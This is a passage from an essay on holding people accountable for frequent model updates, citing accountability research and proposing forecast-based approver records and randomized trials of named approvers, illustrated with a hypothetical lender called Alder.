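The two security cases could affect openness in opposite ways. Sullivan was punished for hiding a breach, not for suffering one, so his case gives others a reason to report. The SEC used SolarWinds employees' internal warnings as evidence against Brown, which might discourage people from putting their worries in writing. A tester at Alder who thinks a new model "feels off" would then mention it only aloud or not at all. A company can reduce this danger by promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports a mistake, while still severely punishing anyone who conceals one. A regulator could make a similar promise to Marsh.

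### Answering for the process or the result

Psychologists have also studied how people behave when they know they will have to explain their decisions. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of this research, found that accountability made people think more carefully mainly when they learned about it before deciding and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. People who learned about it only afterwards tended to defend what they had already done. So telling Marsh in July that she answered for June's updates might only lead her to defend them.

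What people have to explain also matters. In experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people who expected to explain how they made their judgements generally judged better than people who expected to answer only for the results. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied students who had invested in a product that then did badly. The students put less extra money into it if they expected to be judged on how they decided. Setting a minimum target in advance also reduced the extra investment. Both findings support a written change process with rollback triggers, because a manager who has championed a failing update will be tempted to delay rolling it back.

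But people in such experiments usually made a few judgements and got little feedback. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested a situation closer to frequent model updates. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Those who answered for both showed much of each benefit.

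The tournament suggests that holding people accountable for results is fairer and more useful when they make many decisions and soon learn how each one turned out. Cursor's staff are in that position, since customers react to each new version within hours. Alder's repayment figures take years to arrive and leave out everyone it refused, so Marsh should answer mainly for her process on loans. She could answer for results that Alder can see quickly, such as complaints and abandoned applications.

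The forecasters also made their own predictions, while an update's results depend on many people. A company could address this by holding the approver to a forecast. Before each release, Marsh would write down the chance that Alder will have to reverse the update within a month. If she says 5% for each of the year's 48 updates, she should expect two or three reversals. Eight or more would be hard to explain by bad luck, since the chance of that is well under 1% if her estimates were right and the updates were independent. She would be answering for her own judgement, even though other people had made the mistakes. Someone else would have to decide which updates to reverse, because Marsh could otherwise improve her record by leaving bad ones in place.

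Companies that update often could also test whether naming someone works, rather than rely on evidence about auditors and bankers. They could randomly assign half of their updates to a named approver, send the rest through the ordinary process and compare how many they later have to reverse. If naming someone cut reversals from 10% of updates to 5%, a company would need about 430 updates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about seven months at thirty updates a week, but eighteen years at Alder's four a month. The same engineers would work on both groups, so some of the extra care might spread to the updates without a named approver and make the effect look smaller than it is.
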